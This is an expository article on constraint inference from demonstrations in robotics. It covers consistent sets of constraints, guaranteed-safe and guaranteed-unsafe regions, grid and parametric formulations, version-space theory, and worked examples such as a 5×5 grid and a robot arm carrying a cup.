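# Keeping every constraint consistent with safe demonstrations: what limits it in high dimensions

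## The set of constraints that fit a group of safe demonstrations

In constraint inference from demonstrations, a problem in robotics and machine learning, a program (the learner) is given examples of a task done safely and has to work out the rule that kept them safe, such as a region that a robot must never enter. The learner never sees the rule itself or an example that breaks it. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) posed the problem for a single rule shared by many tasks, and much of the vocabulary still in use comes from that paper.

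A robot arm bringing a full cup to a person should take a short path without tipping the cup or coming too close. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations with Grid and Parametric Representations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2019) studies this case with a model of a seven-joint arm. The hidden constraint let the hand turn freely about one axis and tilt by at most 3 degrees about the other two, and it kept the hand's position inside a box. The learner received seven motions and the objective function that they minimized, and had to find the limits.

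### Definitions

The arm's state consists of seven joint angles, but the rule concerns the pose of the hand, which takes three numbers for position and three for orientation. Those six numbers are the coordinates of the *constraint space*, the space in which the unknown rule is stated. A known map takes states and actions to this space (for the arm, the map is just its geometry). The dimension of the constraint space, n, is 6 for the cup. It can be much smaller than the dimension of the state. In the same article, a quadrotor has a twelve-dimensional state and an unknown limit on its three angular velocities, so n is 3.

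A task has a start, a goal and a cost, such as path length. A *demonstration* is a safe trajectory whose cost is at most 1 + δ times the lowest cost of any safe trajectory for the same task, for some known δ.

If a trajectory satisfies all the known constraints (the dynamics, the control limits, the start and the goal) and has a lower cost than a demonstration, the demonstrator would have preferred it if it were allowed. At least one of its states must therefore violate the unknown constraint, which makes it an *unsafe trajectory*. Chou and colleagues generate many of these with a random walk through the set of lower-cost trajectories. If demonstrations are only nearly optimal, they keep the trajectories whose cost is below the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ, since those have a lower cost than even the best safe trajectory.

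With the cup, the shortest motion through joint space swings the hand along an arc that leaves the permitted box. The demonstrated motions press against the side of the box and are longer. That extra length is weak evidence of the constraint, because the learner can infer from it only that some part of the arc is forbidden, not which part.

To go further, the learner needs a *parameterization*, an assumed family of possible unsafe (or safe) sets, each specified by a parameter vector θ. The founding papers use a function g(k, θ) such that a point k of the constraint space is unsafe under θ if g(k, θ) ≤ 0 and safe if g(k, θ) > 0. (Some later papers flip the sign.) For the cup, θ holds twelve numbers, a lower and an upper limit in each of six directions. If the shape of the constraint is unknown, one can instead divide the space into grid cells and let each cell be safe or unsafe independently,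 with the labeling of the grid replacing θ.

The *consistent set* F contains every θ that marks all demonstrated points safe and marks at least one point on each unsafe trajectory unsafe. Machine learning has an older name for the set of hypotheses that agree with all examples, the version space. Two further sets follow from F:

guaranteed-safe set: Gₛ = ⋂ { k : g(k, θ) > 0 }, over all θ in F

guaranteed-unsafe set: Gᵤ = ⋂ { k : g(k, θ) ≤ 0 }, over all θ in F

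A point belongs to Gₛ if every member of F marks it safe, and to Gᵤ if every member marks it unsafe. Members of F disagree on all other points, which form the *undecided region*. The consistency test checks whether a point belongs to Gₛ by labeling it unsafe and checking whether any member of the family still fits the data. If none does, the point is in Gₛ. Labeling the point safe instead tests whether it belongs to Gᵤ.

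In a one-dimensional version of the cup example, the cup spills at a tilt of θ degrees or more, and θ is the only unknown. The demonstrations tilt the cup up to 2 degrees. One unsafe trajectory is the same as a demonstration except that it takes a shortcut and tilts the cup up to 5 degrees. F is therefore the interval 2 < θ ≤ 5. Without seeing a spill, the learner can conclude that tilts up to 2 degrees are guaranteed safe and tilts of 5 or more are guaranteed unsafe, but tilts in between are undecided.

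The guarantee holds if the true parameter is in F, because any label on which all members of F agree is then the true label. Gₛ therefore lies inside the true safe set and Gᵤ inside the true unsafe set. *Constraint Learning in Multi-Agent Dynamic Games from Demonstrations of Local Nash Interactions* (Zhang, Chiu and Chou, 2025) uses the same two intersections for several robots that must avoid each other. It relies on equations that every locally optimal motion satisfies instead of sampled trajectories with lower objective values, but the proof still reduces to showing that the true parameter is in F.

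F can fail to contain the true parameter. If the true unsafe set is L-shaped and the family contains only single boxes, no parameter in the family describes it. If the demonstrator performed worse than δ allows, some trajectories labeled unsafe are actually safe, and F may wrongly exclude the true parameter. Either failure can go unnoticed, because F may remain non-empty and yield confident, wrong labels.

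### Why keep the whole set

Many values of θ usually fit the demonstrations, so a single value from a solver hides how uncertain the constraint is. In *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) describe this as the core problem of constraint learning, since infinitely many constraints can often explain a demonstration and the solver returns only one. In the tilt example, it might return 4.9 degrees. A planner that relied on this value could tilt the cup to 4 degrees and spill the coffee if the true limit were 3. Keeping the whole interval from 2 to 5 degrees shows that a 4-degree tilt might be unsafe.

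The longer article by Chou and colleagues shows how this goes wrong in practice. On a small grid with an obstacle, they represented the unknown rule as a penalty in the reward and found a penalty that made the single demonstration optimal (this is inverse reinforcement learning, which recovers rewards from behavior). From a new start in the bottom right corner, the best path under that penalty ran through the obstacle. With unsafe trajectories and the consistent set, they could mark every cell in the middle row except the leftmost as guaranteed unsafe, and the new path avoided the obstacle. In a continuous example, they gave the learner the obstacle's location and left only the size of the penalty unknown. A coefficient of 0.15 reproduced both demonstrations but still allowed unsafe paths between other starts and goals. Using penalties is partly responsible, since the best path can still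 incur one, but the grid example also shows that an answer can fit all the data and be wrong just outside it.

Many current methods still fit a single constraint. *DEMONSTRATE* (2025), a system that goes from language to robot control, simulates random inputs, keeps the trajectories with lower cost than a demonstration, and solves for one parameter vector that agrees with all of them. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) also uses lower-cost trajectories as evidence, but trains a neural network to represent the constraint. This method doesn't require the constraint's shape or the system's dynamics to be known. On simulated robots, its constraints were more accurate and led to safer behavior than those of earlier methods that also learn from a fixed dataset. However, the network gives a value at every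 point in the space, and that value doesn't show whether the point is near a demonstration or far from all of them.

Keeping the whole set can be useless, because when F is large its members agree on very little. Gₛ can then be tiny, or split into regions with no safe route between them. Chou, Ozay and Berenson planned inside Gₛ in earlier work, but they concede that doing so is impossible in most realistic scenarios. They give the example of a robot arm in a cluttered home, where no trajectory is guaranteed safe unless the demonstrations happen to come right up against every one of the many obstacles.

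They still compute F, but they put a probability distribution over it and plan motions that are safe with a chosen probability, updating the distribution as the robot meets obstacles. This gives up the certificate, but F still matters because only constraints in F receive any probability. Disagreement among candidate constraints is also useful for gathering data. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) draws several plausible constraints from a statistical model of the data and uses them to choose the start and goal of the next demonstration, so that it touches the boundary where the model is least certain. This method doesn't compute F exactly and certifies nothing, but it also needs a range of candidates to represent what the demonstrations leave uncertain.

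### A 5×5 grid, counted out

The 2018 paper has an example small enough to count by hand. The world is a grid of 25 cells, a move goes to any of the eight neighboring cells, and the cost is the length of the path. The unsafe cells form a U. Any subset of the cells might be the unsafe set, so there are 2^25, or 33,554,432, candidates. Chou and colleagues supply four demonstrations and list all shorter paths instead of sampling them, so the result doesn't depend on chance.

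| Demonstrations | Cells visited | Candidates left, safe labels only | Candidates left, unsafe trajectories added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 33,554,432 | 33,554,432 |
| 1 | 7 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 13 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 15 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 17 | 256 | 3 |

With safe labels only, each newly visited cell halves the number of candidate constraints. After four demonstrations, 8 cells remain unvisited, which leaves 2^8 = 256 candidates. One of them is the empty set, in which no cell is unsafe. It fits any number of safe demonstrations, so safe labels alone can never certify any cell as unsafe.

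The first unsafe trajectory rules out the empty set. How many other candidates an unsafe trajectory rules out depends on how many unvisited cells it crosses. If it crosses three, it rules out only the one in eight candidates in which all three are safe. If it crosses one, it rules out half of the candidates and shows that the cell is unsafe.

Three candidates remain. Marking an unvisited cell unsafe can never contradict the data, because no demonstration touches the cell and an unsafe trajectory only requires that at least one of its cells be unsafe. The candidate that marks all 8 unvisited cells unsafe therefore always survives. The paper reports that two cells are uncertain at the end, so the other 6 have the same label in all three survivors. That label must be "unsafe", because it is their label in the all-unsafe candidate. Some lower-cost path crosses both uncertain cells and otherwise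 only safe cells, so the two cannot both be safe. That leaves three of their four possible labelings: one cell unsafe, the other unsafe, or both. In total, 17 cells are guaranteed safe, 6 are guaranteed unsafe and 2 are undecided.

Additional shorter paths would not break the tie. According to Chou and colleagues, no task on this grid has a shorter path that passes through only one of the two cells, so using path length as the cost cannot separate them. The table shows something similar. From the second demonstration on, both columns fall by a factor of exactly four each time, entirely because of the two newly visited cells. The shorter paths that came with the third and fourth demonstrations ruled out nothing that earlier ones had not.

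A solver that stops at its first answer returns only one of the three remaining constraints. Two of the three leave one of the disputed cells open, so a planner using either could send a robot through that cell.

### What can grow

Counting candidates works for 25 cells. Four quantities decide how quickly it stops working, and they don't move together.

One limit is the dimension n, because the number of grid cells grows exponentially with it. With ten cells per axis, a grid has 100 cells in the plane and a million in the six-dimensional space of the cup, and the number of candidate labelings is 2 raised to the number of cells. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) moved from grids to parameterized families because of this growth, and because a learner using a grid can guarantee safety only for cells that a demonstration has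 visited.

The number of parameters grows far more slowly for a simple shape such as a box, which has 2n. A polytope whose faces may point in any direction needs n + 1 numbers for each face, and it can have many faces. The number of parameters also grows with the number of pieces in the unsafe set. For a continuous version of the U-shaped obstacle, the longer article by Chou and colleagues uses three boxes in the plane, which take 3 × 4 = 12 parameters, as many as the single box for the cup in six dimensions. The three-box problem is harder, though, because the learner also has to decide which box accounts for which unsafe trajectory.

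The last quantity is the amount of data, the only one of the four that one wants to increase. For the cup, Chou and colleagues sampled 250,000 lower-cost trajectories and used 15,000 of them. Each added trajectory can only shrink F, so it can only enlarge the two guaranteed sets, but it also adds conditions to the program that a solver has to work through each time someone queries a point.

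## Testing whether all consistent constraints agree about a point

Nobody has to write down the consistent set F to use it. To plan a safe motion, a robot needs to know whether particular points are safe, and running the consistency test twice on a point k, once with each label, settles that as far as the data allow. Chou and colleagues describe this as querying an oracle with three possible answers:

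- k is guaranteed safe if forcing it to be unsafe leaves no θ that fits.
- k is guaranteed unsafe if forcing it to be safe leaves no θ that fits.
- k is undecided if some θ fits either way.

If no constraint in the family fits the data whether the point is labeled safe or unsafe, F, the set of consistent constraints, is empty. The data are inconsistent with the family or with each other, and the test is meaningless until the cause is found.

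Suppose a robot moves in a plane, the unsafe set is a single axis-aligned box, and we use only two facts from the data. The point (4, 5) is unsafe, because every other state on some unsafe trajectory lies on a demonstration. The point (6, 6) is safe, because a demonstration passes through it. If (8, 7) were also unsafe, the box would have to cover everything from 4 to 8 in the first coordinate and from 5 to 7 in the second. That includes (6, 6), which is safe, so (8, 7) is guaranteed safe even though no demonstration went there. The same argument shows that every point whose coordinates are both at least 6 is safe. But (8, 5.5) is undecided, because a box from (4, 5) to (8, 5.5) would make it unsafe without covering (6, 6), while a tiny box around (4, 5) would leave it safe.

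This extrapolation comes entirely from the family, and a grid of independent cells allows none.

In practice one run per point is enough. Solving the problem once, without any query, gives some θ in F. If that θ marks k safe, then k can't be guaranteed unsafe, and only the run that forces k to be unsafe is still needed. Any other θ found later is worth storing, because if two stored parameters classify a point differently, the point is undecided and needs no further solving.

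The test also works on a whole path. Adding a planned path to the data as an unsafe trajectory requires at least one of its states to be unsafe. If no constraint fits the resulting data, every consistent constraint marks the entire path safe. Adding the path as a safe demonstration instead tests whether it must be unsafe, which can reveal unsafe paths that Gₛ and Gᵤ don't identify. In the 5×5 grid, a path through both undecided cells is unsafe under all three remaining constraints, although neither cell is guaranteed unsafe.

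### Why the answers are correct

By Theorem 1 of Chou and colleagues, in discrete time, if the constraint family contains the true constraint, with parameter θ*, then Gₛ lies inside the true safe set and Gᵤ lies inside the true unsafe set.

1. θ* belongs to F. It marks every demonstrated state safe, because the demonstrations are safe, and it marks at least one state on each unsafe trajectory unsafe, because each of those trajectories breaks the true constraint.
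2. Suppose k is truly unsafe, but forcing it to be unsafe leaves no θ that fits. θ* fits all the data and also marks k unsafe, so it does fit. This is a contradiction, so a point that passes the test for Gₛ is truly safe.
3. Exchanging "safe" and "unsafe" in step 2 gives the result for Gᵤ.

The guarantee doesn't depend on probability or on the amount of data. Answers from one demonstration are as reliable as those from a thousand, but fewer of them are definite. Discarding data is also safe because it can only enlarge F, and if all members of a set agree about a point, so do all members of any subset. When a program takes too long to solve, one can therefore leave out most of the unsafe trajectories, which reduces coverage but not correctness. For the same reason, using a larger family than necessary doesn't weaken the guarantee.

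The experimental results match the theorem. For the seven-joint arm with optimal demonstrations, every point that Chou and colleagues certified had the right label. A neural network trained on the same trajectories mislabeled some of those points, and its accuracy sometimes fell as demonstrations were added.

Continuous time is harder because a real arm moves continuously, but the program contains only sampled states. If a lower-cost trajectory passes through a thin obstacle between two samples, all of its sampled states are safe. The requirement that one of them be unsafe is then false, which excludes θ* from F. Chou and colleagues show that Gᵤ can then extend beyond the true unsafe set, by at most the greatest distance between two points on the same sampled unsafe trajectory.

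They also state that Gₛ stays inside the true safe set, but their argument assumes that θ* is in F, and the claim can fail when it isn't. Suppose the obstacle is a thin wall around x = 4.5, and a lower-cost trajectory along the x-axis is sampled at whole numbers. If demonstrations cross the axis at every sample except x = 3, the program must mark (3, 0) unsafe. Any box containing both (3, 0) and the wall point (4.5, 0) must also contain (4, 0), which a demonstration visited. Every consistent box therefore marks (4.5, 0) safe, and a robot relying on the certificate would hit the wall. One remedy is to require only that some point within half a time step's travel of a sampled state is unsafe. This is always true, so θ* stays in F.

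The mixed-integer program for polytopes can also exclude θ* if its constant M is too small. The solver selects at least one state on each unsafe trajectory to lie in the polytope. To switch off the polytope's limits for the other states, the program loosens them by M. If a box ends at 2 and M is 3, an unselected state at 10 still breaks the loosened limit of 5, so the program rejects the true box. Theorem 1 therefore requires M to be large enough that no state breaks a loosened limit.

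### When the solver runs out of time

We can prove that some θ fits by substituting it into the conditions, but proving that none fits requires ruling out every member of the family. A mixed-integer solver does this by splitting the problem into cases according to its 0-or-1 variables and showing that each case has no solution. Until it has ruled out the last case, that case could still contain a θ that fits.

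If the solver hits its time limit during this test, it has proved nothing, so the learner should leave the point undecided. This can make Gₛ and Gᵤ smaller than necessary, but everything in them is still correct. The undecided region then includes both points where consistent constraints disagree and points that the solver didn't finish. The learner should record which are which, because another demonstration may settle a real disagreement, while an unfinished point may only need a longer run.

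Failing to find a θ, even after a long search, does not prove that none exists. In the 5×5 grid, 3 of the 33,554,432 possible labelings fit the data, so a random labeling has about a 1 in 11 million chance of fitting. A learner that tried a million random labelings would probably find none that fit. If it took that as proof that none exist, it would declare every cell both guaranteed safe and guaranteed unsafe.

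Rounding raises a smaller version of the same issue. Solvers generally can't impose a strict inequality such as g(k, θ) > 0. Replacing it with g(k, θ) ≥ 0 makes F slightly larger, which is harmless. Requiring a small positive margin instead makes F smaller and might remove θ*, since the optimal safe path often runs along the boundary of the unsafe set.

When F is empty, Chou and colleagues let the program ignore some unsafe trajectories and minimize how many it ignores. They did this for five arm motions that a person recorded in virtual reality. The motions were not quite optimal, and the learned unsafe set was slightly too large. This is a sensible way to get an answer from imperfect data, but Theorem 1 no longer applies, and the ignored trajectories may not be the ones with wrong labels.

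### From single points to cubes

A continuous space has infinitely many points, so testing them one at a time can't certify a region. Chou and colleagues solve this with a program that they call volume extraction. To certify a safe region around k, the program looks for the nearest point k′ that some consistent constraint marks unsafe:

minimize ε over θ, k′ and ε, such that

- θ fits all the data,
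- k′ differs from k by at most ε in every coordinate,
- g(k′, θ) ≤ 0.

If the minimum is ε*, every point closer to k than ε* is safe under all consistent constraints, so any cube centered on k with half-width less than ε* lies inside Gₛ. Replacing the last condition with g(k′, θ) > 0 gives a cube inside Gᵤ.

In the example with one box in the plane, the minimum for the query (8, 7) is 1, because points just below 6 in the second coordinate are undecided. That certifies a square from 7 to 9 in the first coordinate and from 6 to 8 in the second. A query at (20, 20) would certify a square with a half-width of 14. The choice of query matters a lot because the nearest undecided point limits the cube in every direction, including directions where it could otherwise extend further.

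Mixed-integer solvers keep a lower bound on the minimum ε, which rises as they work through cases. If the solver runs out of time on this program, any cube smaller than that bound is still certified. The best ε found so far doesn't certify a cube, because it is the distance to some undecided point and there may be a closer one. This program is harder than a test at a single point because k′ is unknown as well as θ. The conditions are still linear for boxes, but for a polytope whose faces may point in any direction they contain products of unknowns.

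Volume extraction needs many cubes to cover a region, and the number rises quickly with the dimension. A cube with a half-width of 0.1 covers 4% of the unit square but only 0.0064% of the unit cube in six dimensions. Chou and colleagues ran the program at random points in the plane to learn a diagonal I-shaped obstacle. For the arm and the quadrotor, they used a faster method that works because the constraint is a single box.

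### Boundary sets and stored data

Machine learning researchers faced the problem of representing F decades earlier. Tom Mitchell's *Version Spaces* (1977) presented a way to find, without backtracking, every rule that fits a set of positive and negative examples, and discussed its use in Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules for chemical spectroscopy. In 1982 Mitchell proposed storing the version space, the set of all rules that fit, by its two boundaries. S contains the most specific of these rules, which cover as little as possible, and G contains the most general. Every rule that fits lies between the two, so checking the boundaries is enough to classify a new example.

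The cup task is an example. Its safe set is a box, and the demonstrated poses are positive examples. The most specific box is the smallest one that contains them all, and it is unique. *Quantifying the inductive bias in concept learning* (Haussler, 1986) uses this box to test consistency. The test finds the smallest and largest values of each attribute among the positive examples, then checks whether the box they define contains a negative example. If it does, no box fits the data. This takes a single pass through the data, but it relies on accepting any box that fits. The paper also shows that finding a consistent rule with the fewest conditions is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general.

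Haussler (1988), in *Quantifying Inductive Bias*, showed that the general boundary G can grow exponentially with the number of examples, even when the rules are simple conjunctions (lists of conditions that must all hold) and S never has more than one member. Suppose there are 60 yes-or-no attributes and a positive example with "yes" for all of them. There are also 30 negative examples. The first has "no" for attributes 1 and 2 and "yes" elsewhere, the second has "no" for attributes 3 and 4 and "yes" elsewhere, and so on. To exclude the first negative example, a rule must require "yes" for attribute 1 or attribute 2, and the same applies to each of the other pairs. The most general rules require "yes" for exactly one attribute per pair, so after 31 examples G has 2^30 members, more than a billion.

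The 31 examples themselves fit in a small table. *Polynomial-Time Learning with Version Spaces* (Hirsh, 1992) kept S but replaced G with a list of the negative examples. When attributes take values from a hierarchy (a square is a polygon, which is a shape), this made the worst-case running time polynomial in the amount of data.

Hirsh, Mishra and Pitt (1997), in *Version Spaces Without Boundary Sets*, dropped both boundaries. They showed that most of the usual operations on a version space can run efficiently on the training data alone if one can efficiently solve the consistency problem, which is to decide whether any rule in the class classifies all the examples correctly. Classifying a new example works like the test at a point k. One adds the example with one label, checks whether any rule fits all the examples, and repeats with the other label. To combine the knowledge of two learners,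 one only has to merge their lists of examples.

This also makes version spaces usable where the boundaries are infinite or not well defined. Hirsh, Mishra and Pitt (2004), in *Version spaces and the consistency problem*, strengthened the result to an equivalence, showing that efficient reasoning with a version space is possible if and only if the consistency problem has an efficient algorithm. One direction follows because testing whether the version space is empty is the consistency problem. Their new tractable cases include halfspaces, where a flat boundary separates positive from negative points. The boundary can usually tilt in infinitely many ways and still fit the data, so the extremes can't be listed, but a linear program can test whether any halfspace fits.

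*Consistency-Checking Problems* (Ganian, Khazaliya and Simonov, 2023) builds on a finding by Brand, Ganian and Simonov about learning from random examples. For a very wide range of learning problems, that finding links efficient learning to an efficient search for a consistent hypothesis. Here "efficient" means that the running time may grow very quickly with one chosen parameter but not with the size of the input. This is a natural standard for unsafe sets made of a few boxes, where the number of boxes could be the parameter. However, demonstrations aren't random examples, so the result doesn't show how many of them a robot needs.

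The classical examples are also single points with known labels. An unsafe trajectory is a group of points, at least one of which is unsafe. Forcing a label on k and solving again works just as well for this data, but Haussler's single pass doesn't work, because the learner doesn't know which states the unsafe box must contain.

*Learning Conjunctive Concepts in Structural Domains* (Haussler, 1989) describes a similar difficulty when each example is a scene containing several objects, such as toy blocks. Even with only two objects per scene, deciding whether any conjunctive rule fits the sample is NP-complete. This limits Mitchell's approach whatever the representation. For any fixed number of objects per scene, the paper shows that efficient learning becomes possible if the learner can also ask whether everything covered by a proposed rule belongs to the target concept. A robot would have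 to ask a person whether a whole proposed region is off limits, which recorded demonstrations can't always answer.

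## Grid cells

Chou and colleagues started in 2018 with the grid, which assumes nothing about the shape of the constraint. Each of the G cells has a variable O(z), which is 1 if cell z is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. A trajectory becomes the list of cells that its states fall in, and the learner has to solve this problem:

find O(z) in {0, 1} for all G cells, such that

- the sum of O(z) over the cells of each demonstration is 0,
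- the sum of O(z) over the cells of each unsafe trajectory is at least 1.

The first condition makes every demonstrated cell safe, and the second puts at least one unsafe cell on every unsafe trajectory.

To find the guaranteed-unsafe cells, Chou and colleagues use an integer-programming solver to run the consistency test separately on each cell, skipping the demonstrated ones. This takes up to G integer problems, which can run in parallel.

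### A test without a solver

The solver is unnecessary. This follows directly from the two conditions, though the argument is not from Chou and colleagues. Among the cells of an unsafe trajectory that no demonstration visits, at least one must be unsafe.

1. Mark every undemonstrated cell unsafe. This labeling fits the data, unless some unsafe trajectory has no leftover cells at all. In that case the data contradict each other and no labeling fits.
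2. No undemonstrated cell is ever guaranteed safe, because the labeling in step 1 marks it unsafe.
3. Now change one undemonstrated cell z to safe and leave the others unsafe. If this doesn't fit, no labeling with z safe fits, because every other one has fewer unsafe cells. It fails to fit only if z is the sole leftover cell of some unsafe trajectory.

A cell is guaranteed unsafe exactly when it is the only undemonstrated cell on some unsafe trajectory. One pass through the data finds all such cells.

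Suppose a demonstration visits cells A, B and C. An unsafe trajectory through A, D and C then shows that D is unsafe, while another through A, E, F and C shows only that at least one of E and F is unsafe. If a second demonstration visits E, then F is guaranteed unsafe. If E were instead found to be unsafe, F could still be either safe or unsafe.

In the 5×5 grid, each cell first visited in the third or fourth demonstration only halved the number of candidate constraints, so its label gave no information about other cells. All six guaranteed-unsafe cells were already known after the second demonstration.

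The same pass works for whole paths. A planned path is guaranteed unsafe exactly when it crosses all the cells left in some unsafe trajectory after removing the demonstrated ones, and guaranteed safe only if it stays in demonstrated cells.

The test only requires a scan of the data, so the main limit on a grid is the number of cells, each of which needs its own evidence. Each state in a demonstration can show at most one cell to be safe, and each unsafe trajectory can show at most one to be unsafe. At ten cells per axis, a grid has a million cells in six dimensions and 10^30 in thirty.

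The cup task in Chou and colleagues has seven demonstrations of six states each and 15,000 unsafe trajectories. On a six-dimensional grid with ten cells per axis, these could certify at most 42 cells as safe and 15,000 as unsafe, or about 1.5% of the million cells. On a thirty-dimensional grid with ten cells per axis, a robot that visited a billion new cells every second would need about 30 trillion years to visit them all.

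### Where the hard problems come in

Integer programming becomes useful when the goal is one good labeling instead of the cells on which all labelings agree. An obvious choice is the labeling with the fewest unsafe cells. Finding it requires the smallest set of cells that includes a leftover cell from every unsafe trajectory, which is the minimum hitting set problem. This problem is NP-hard even if every trajectory has only two leftover cells, because it is then the vertex cover problem. The objective is also dangerous for a robot, since it labels as many disputed cells safe as the data allow.

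Chou and colleagues favor smooth answers by minimizing the squared differences between the labels of neighboring cells. For 0/1 labels, this sum is the number of neighboring pairs whose labels differ. They also solve a version in which labels can take any value between 0 and 1, and interpret these values as probabilities. They note that neither version guarantees a cautious answer.

Counting the consistent labelings is also hard. Each unsafe trajectory contributes a clause such as "E or F is unsafe", and all the clauses must hold. Since no clause contains a "not", together they form a monotone formula, and the number of consistent labelings is the number of its solutions. Nobody knows an efficient way to count these exactly, even when every clause has only two cells.

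A learner would use the count of consistent labelings to estimate how likely a disputed cell is to be unsafe. In the 5×5 grid, each disputed cell is unsafe in two of the three solutions. But a cell that appears in no clause is unsafe in exactly half of the consistent labelings, and that 50% results from the counting method rather than from any evidence about the cell.

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that Chou and colleagues give no principled way to rank the constraints that fit. They assume that a demonstrator chooses each allowed trajectory with a probability proportional to e raised to its reward. Forbidding a cell that the demonstrations avoid rules out other trajectories and so makes the demonstrations more likely. The best constraint is the one that rules out the trajectories with the highest total probability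 without forbidding any demonstration.

Under this measure, adding another undemonstrated cell never makes the constraint worse. If the learner can forbid any number of cells, marking every undemonstrated cell unsafe is again one of the most likely answers. The useful output is therefore the order in which the algorithm adds constraints. This order helps a person decide where to look first, but it doesn't show that a cell is unsafe.

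### Only the edge of the unsafe set

Some unsafe cells stay undecided however many demonstrations the learner gets. Chou and colleagues prove that any state that can be guaranteed unsafe lies within Δx of the boundary of the unsafe set, where Δx is the farthest the system can move in one time step. Under the test above, a trajectory certifies one of its states as unsafe only if all its other states are in demonstrated cells and are therefore safe. The unsafe state is then one step away from a safe one, and the boundary lies between them.

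If a robot moves at most 0.5 per step and the obstacle is a square with sides of 4, no trajectory can certify a state in the central 3×3 square. States can therefore be certified in at most 7 of the obstacle's 16 units of area, or 44%. A certified cell can extend a little deeper, since the whole cell gets the label. In continuous time the step shrinks to zero, and only states on the boundary, which has no volume, can be certified.

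Reaching even this outer shell requires trajectories with a single leftover cell, and a random lower-cost trajectory will usually have many. Chou and colleagues get around this by holding most of a demonstration fixed and resampling a short piece, which can be as short as a single waypoint. If the cost adds up over time steps, lowering the cost of that piece lowers the cost of the whole trajectory.

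We can work out what this gives for the cost in their first experiment, the sum of squared step lengths. Let a, b and c be three consecutive waypoints of a demonstration, and let m be the midpoint between a and c. The cost of the two steps is

|a − b|² + |b − c|² = 2|b − m|² + |a − c|²/2.

Moving b closer to m, the midpoint of a and c, lowers the cost. If the demonstration is optimal, every point closer to m than b is must therefore be unsafe, provided the robot can reach it from a and get from there to c. For example, if a = (0, 0), b = (0.3, 0.2) and c = (0.6, 0), then m = (0.3, 0), and under these conditions the single bend at b shows that the disk of radius 0.2 around m is unsafe.

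The formula also shows when a demonstration is useless. If the robot moves along a straight wall in even steps, each waypoint is the midpoint of its neighbors, and the disk has radius zero. Using path length as the cost has the same weakness, because a straight path can't be shortened.

The dynamics also matter, because if only one sequence of controls leads from the start to the goal, there is no alternative trajectory to learn from.

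### Cells that straddle the boundary

So far, each cell has been entirely safe or entirely unsafe. Chou and colleagues call such a grid aligned with the unsafe set, and they prove that in discrete time every guaranteed-unsafe cell on it is truly unsafe. The 2018 paper instead required the unsafe set to be thick enough. For continuous trajectories, they also require the learner to take at least one sample in every cell that a trajectory crosses. The samples then can't miss a thin wall that the trajectory crosses, because on an aligned grid the wall fills every cell it occupies.

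An unknown obstacle will rarely line up with a grid chosen beforehand. Chou and colleagues state that the guaranteed-unsafe cells then still lie within the true unsafe set expanded by a margin R\*, the radius of the smallest ball that can hold any one cell. For square cells 0.1 wide, R\* is about 0.07.

This margin is too small. If the obstacle covers only one corner of a cell and an unsafe trajectory passes through that corner, the whole cell may be certified, even though its opposite corner is 0.14 from the obstacle. The margin has to be the full diagonal of the cell, which is 2R\*.

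Even the diagonal is enough only if no demonstration enters a mixed cell, one that is partly safe and partly unsafe. Suppose the cells are 1 wide and a wall begins at x = 4.5. A demonstration stops at x = 4.4, so the program marks the cell from 4 to 5 safe. A lower-cost trajectory hits the wall at x = 4.7, in the same cell, and later passes through open space that no demonstration has visited. If demonstrations have visited all the trajectory's other cells, the program certifies the cell in open space as unsafe, however far it is from the wall. The error can be as large as the distance between two points on the trajectory, plus the diagonal of a cell.

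Cells labeled guaranteed safe can also be partly unsafe. A robot that relies on the label of the cell from 4 to 5 can drive to 4.7 and hit the wall. Optimal demonstrations often run along the edge of an obstacle, so on a misaligned grid they will frequently enter mixed cells.

Chou and colleagues recognize that misalignment can force safe states to be labeled unsafe and leave the program with no solution. When that happens, they drop the unsafe trajectory that causes the conflict. But in the example with the wall, no conflict arises, so the wrong label stays until a demonstration passes through the cell.

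### What the experiments recovered

The main gridded experiments in Chou and colleagues all have obstacles in the plane. The first is a U-shaped obstacle and a robot that can move in any direction by up to 0.5 per step. With cells 0.1 wide, 11 demonstrations and 300,000 unsafe trajectories, the guaranteed-unsafe cells covered much less than the true U. As the calculation with the disk suggests, they missed the parts along the long straight edges, where no shorter path has just one state. The smoothest 0/1 labeling, on the other hand, matched the true U exactly. (So did a later version that assumed three boxes, with only six of the demonstrations.)

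The second experiment has two obstacles and a robot whose controls set its acceleration, so its state has four dimensions. The results were similar. In both experiments, every guaranteed-unsafe cell was truly unsafe. Straight lines drawn between the waypoints of some demonstrations seem to cut through the obstacles, which is allowed because only the waypoints have to be safe.

The third system is a Dubins car, which drives forward along curves of limited sharpness. It moves in continuous time, and the experiment did not enforce the condition of one sample per crossed cell. The smoothest labeling came close to the true obstacle, but some guaranteed-unsafe cells were outside the obstacle. Chou and colleagues trace two of these cells to trajectories that detoured through safe cells and offset the extra cost by cutting through the obstacle.

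They point out that these errors are consistent with their theorem, which allows a margin of 8.2 here. But the map they plot is only about 8 units wide, so that margin rules out almost nothing. They are right that the bound is conservative in practice, since few cells were wrong and more demonstrations tend to correct them, but this is an empirical observation about one car and one obstacle.

Two further tests used the same car model. In a driving simulator, a person steered around a box and between trees. Chou and colleagues treated any trajectory with less than 90% of the person's cost as certainly unsafe. For trajectories between 90% and 100%, the probability of being unsafe fell from 1 to 0. The error was the highest of all their gridded experiments, which they expected because some labels were likely to be wrong.

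In the other test, the unknown constraint was a limit on the slope of the ground. The constraint space had only one dimension, and a grid with steps of 0.005 recovered the limit of 0.05 exactly from one demonstration.

### Other ways to divide the space

In *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference*, Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2021) extended Scobee and Sastry's ranking method to continuous motion. They use one grid to approximate the dynamics and another for the candidate constraints. For each move between two cells of the first grid, they simulate the continuous motion and record every candidate constraint it crosses, so that the model can't jump over an obstacle.

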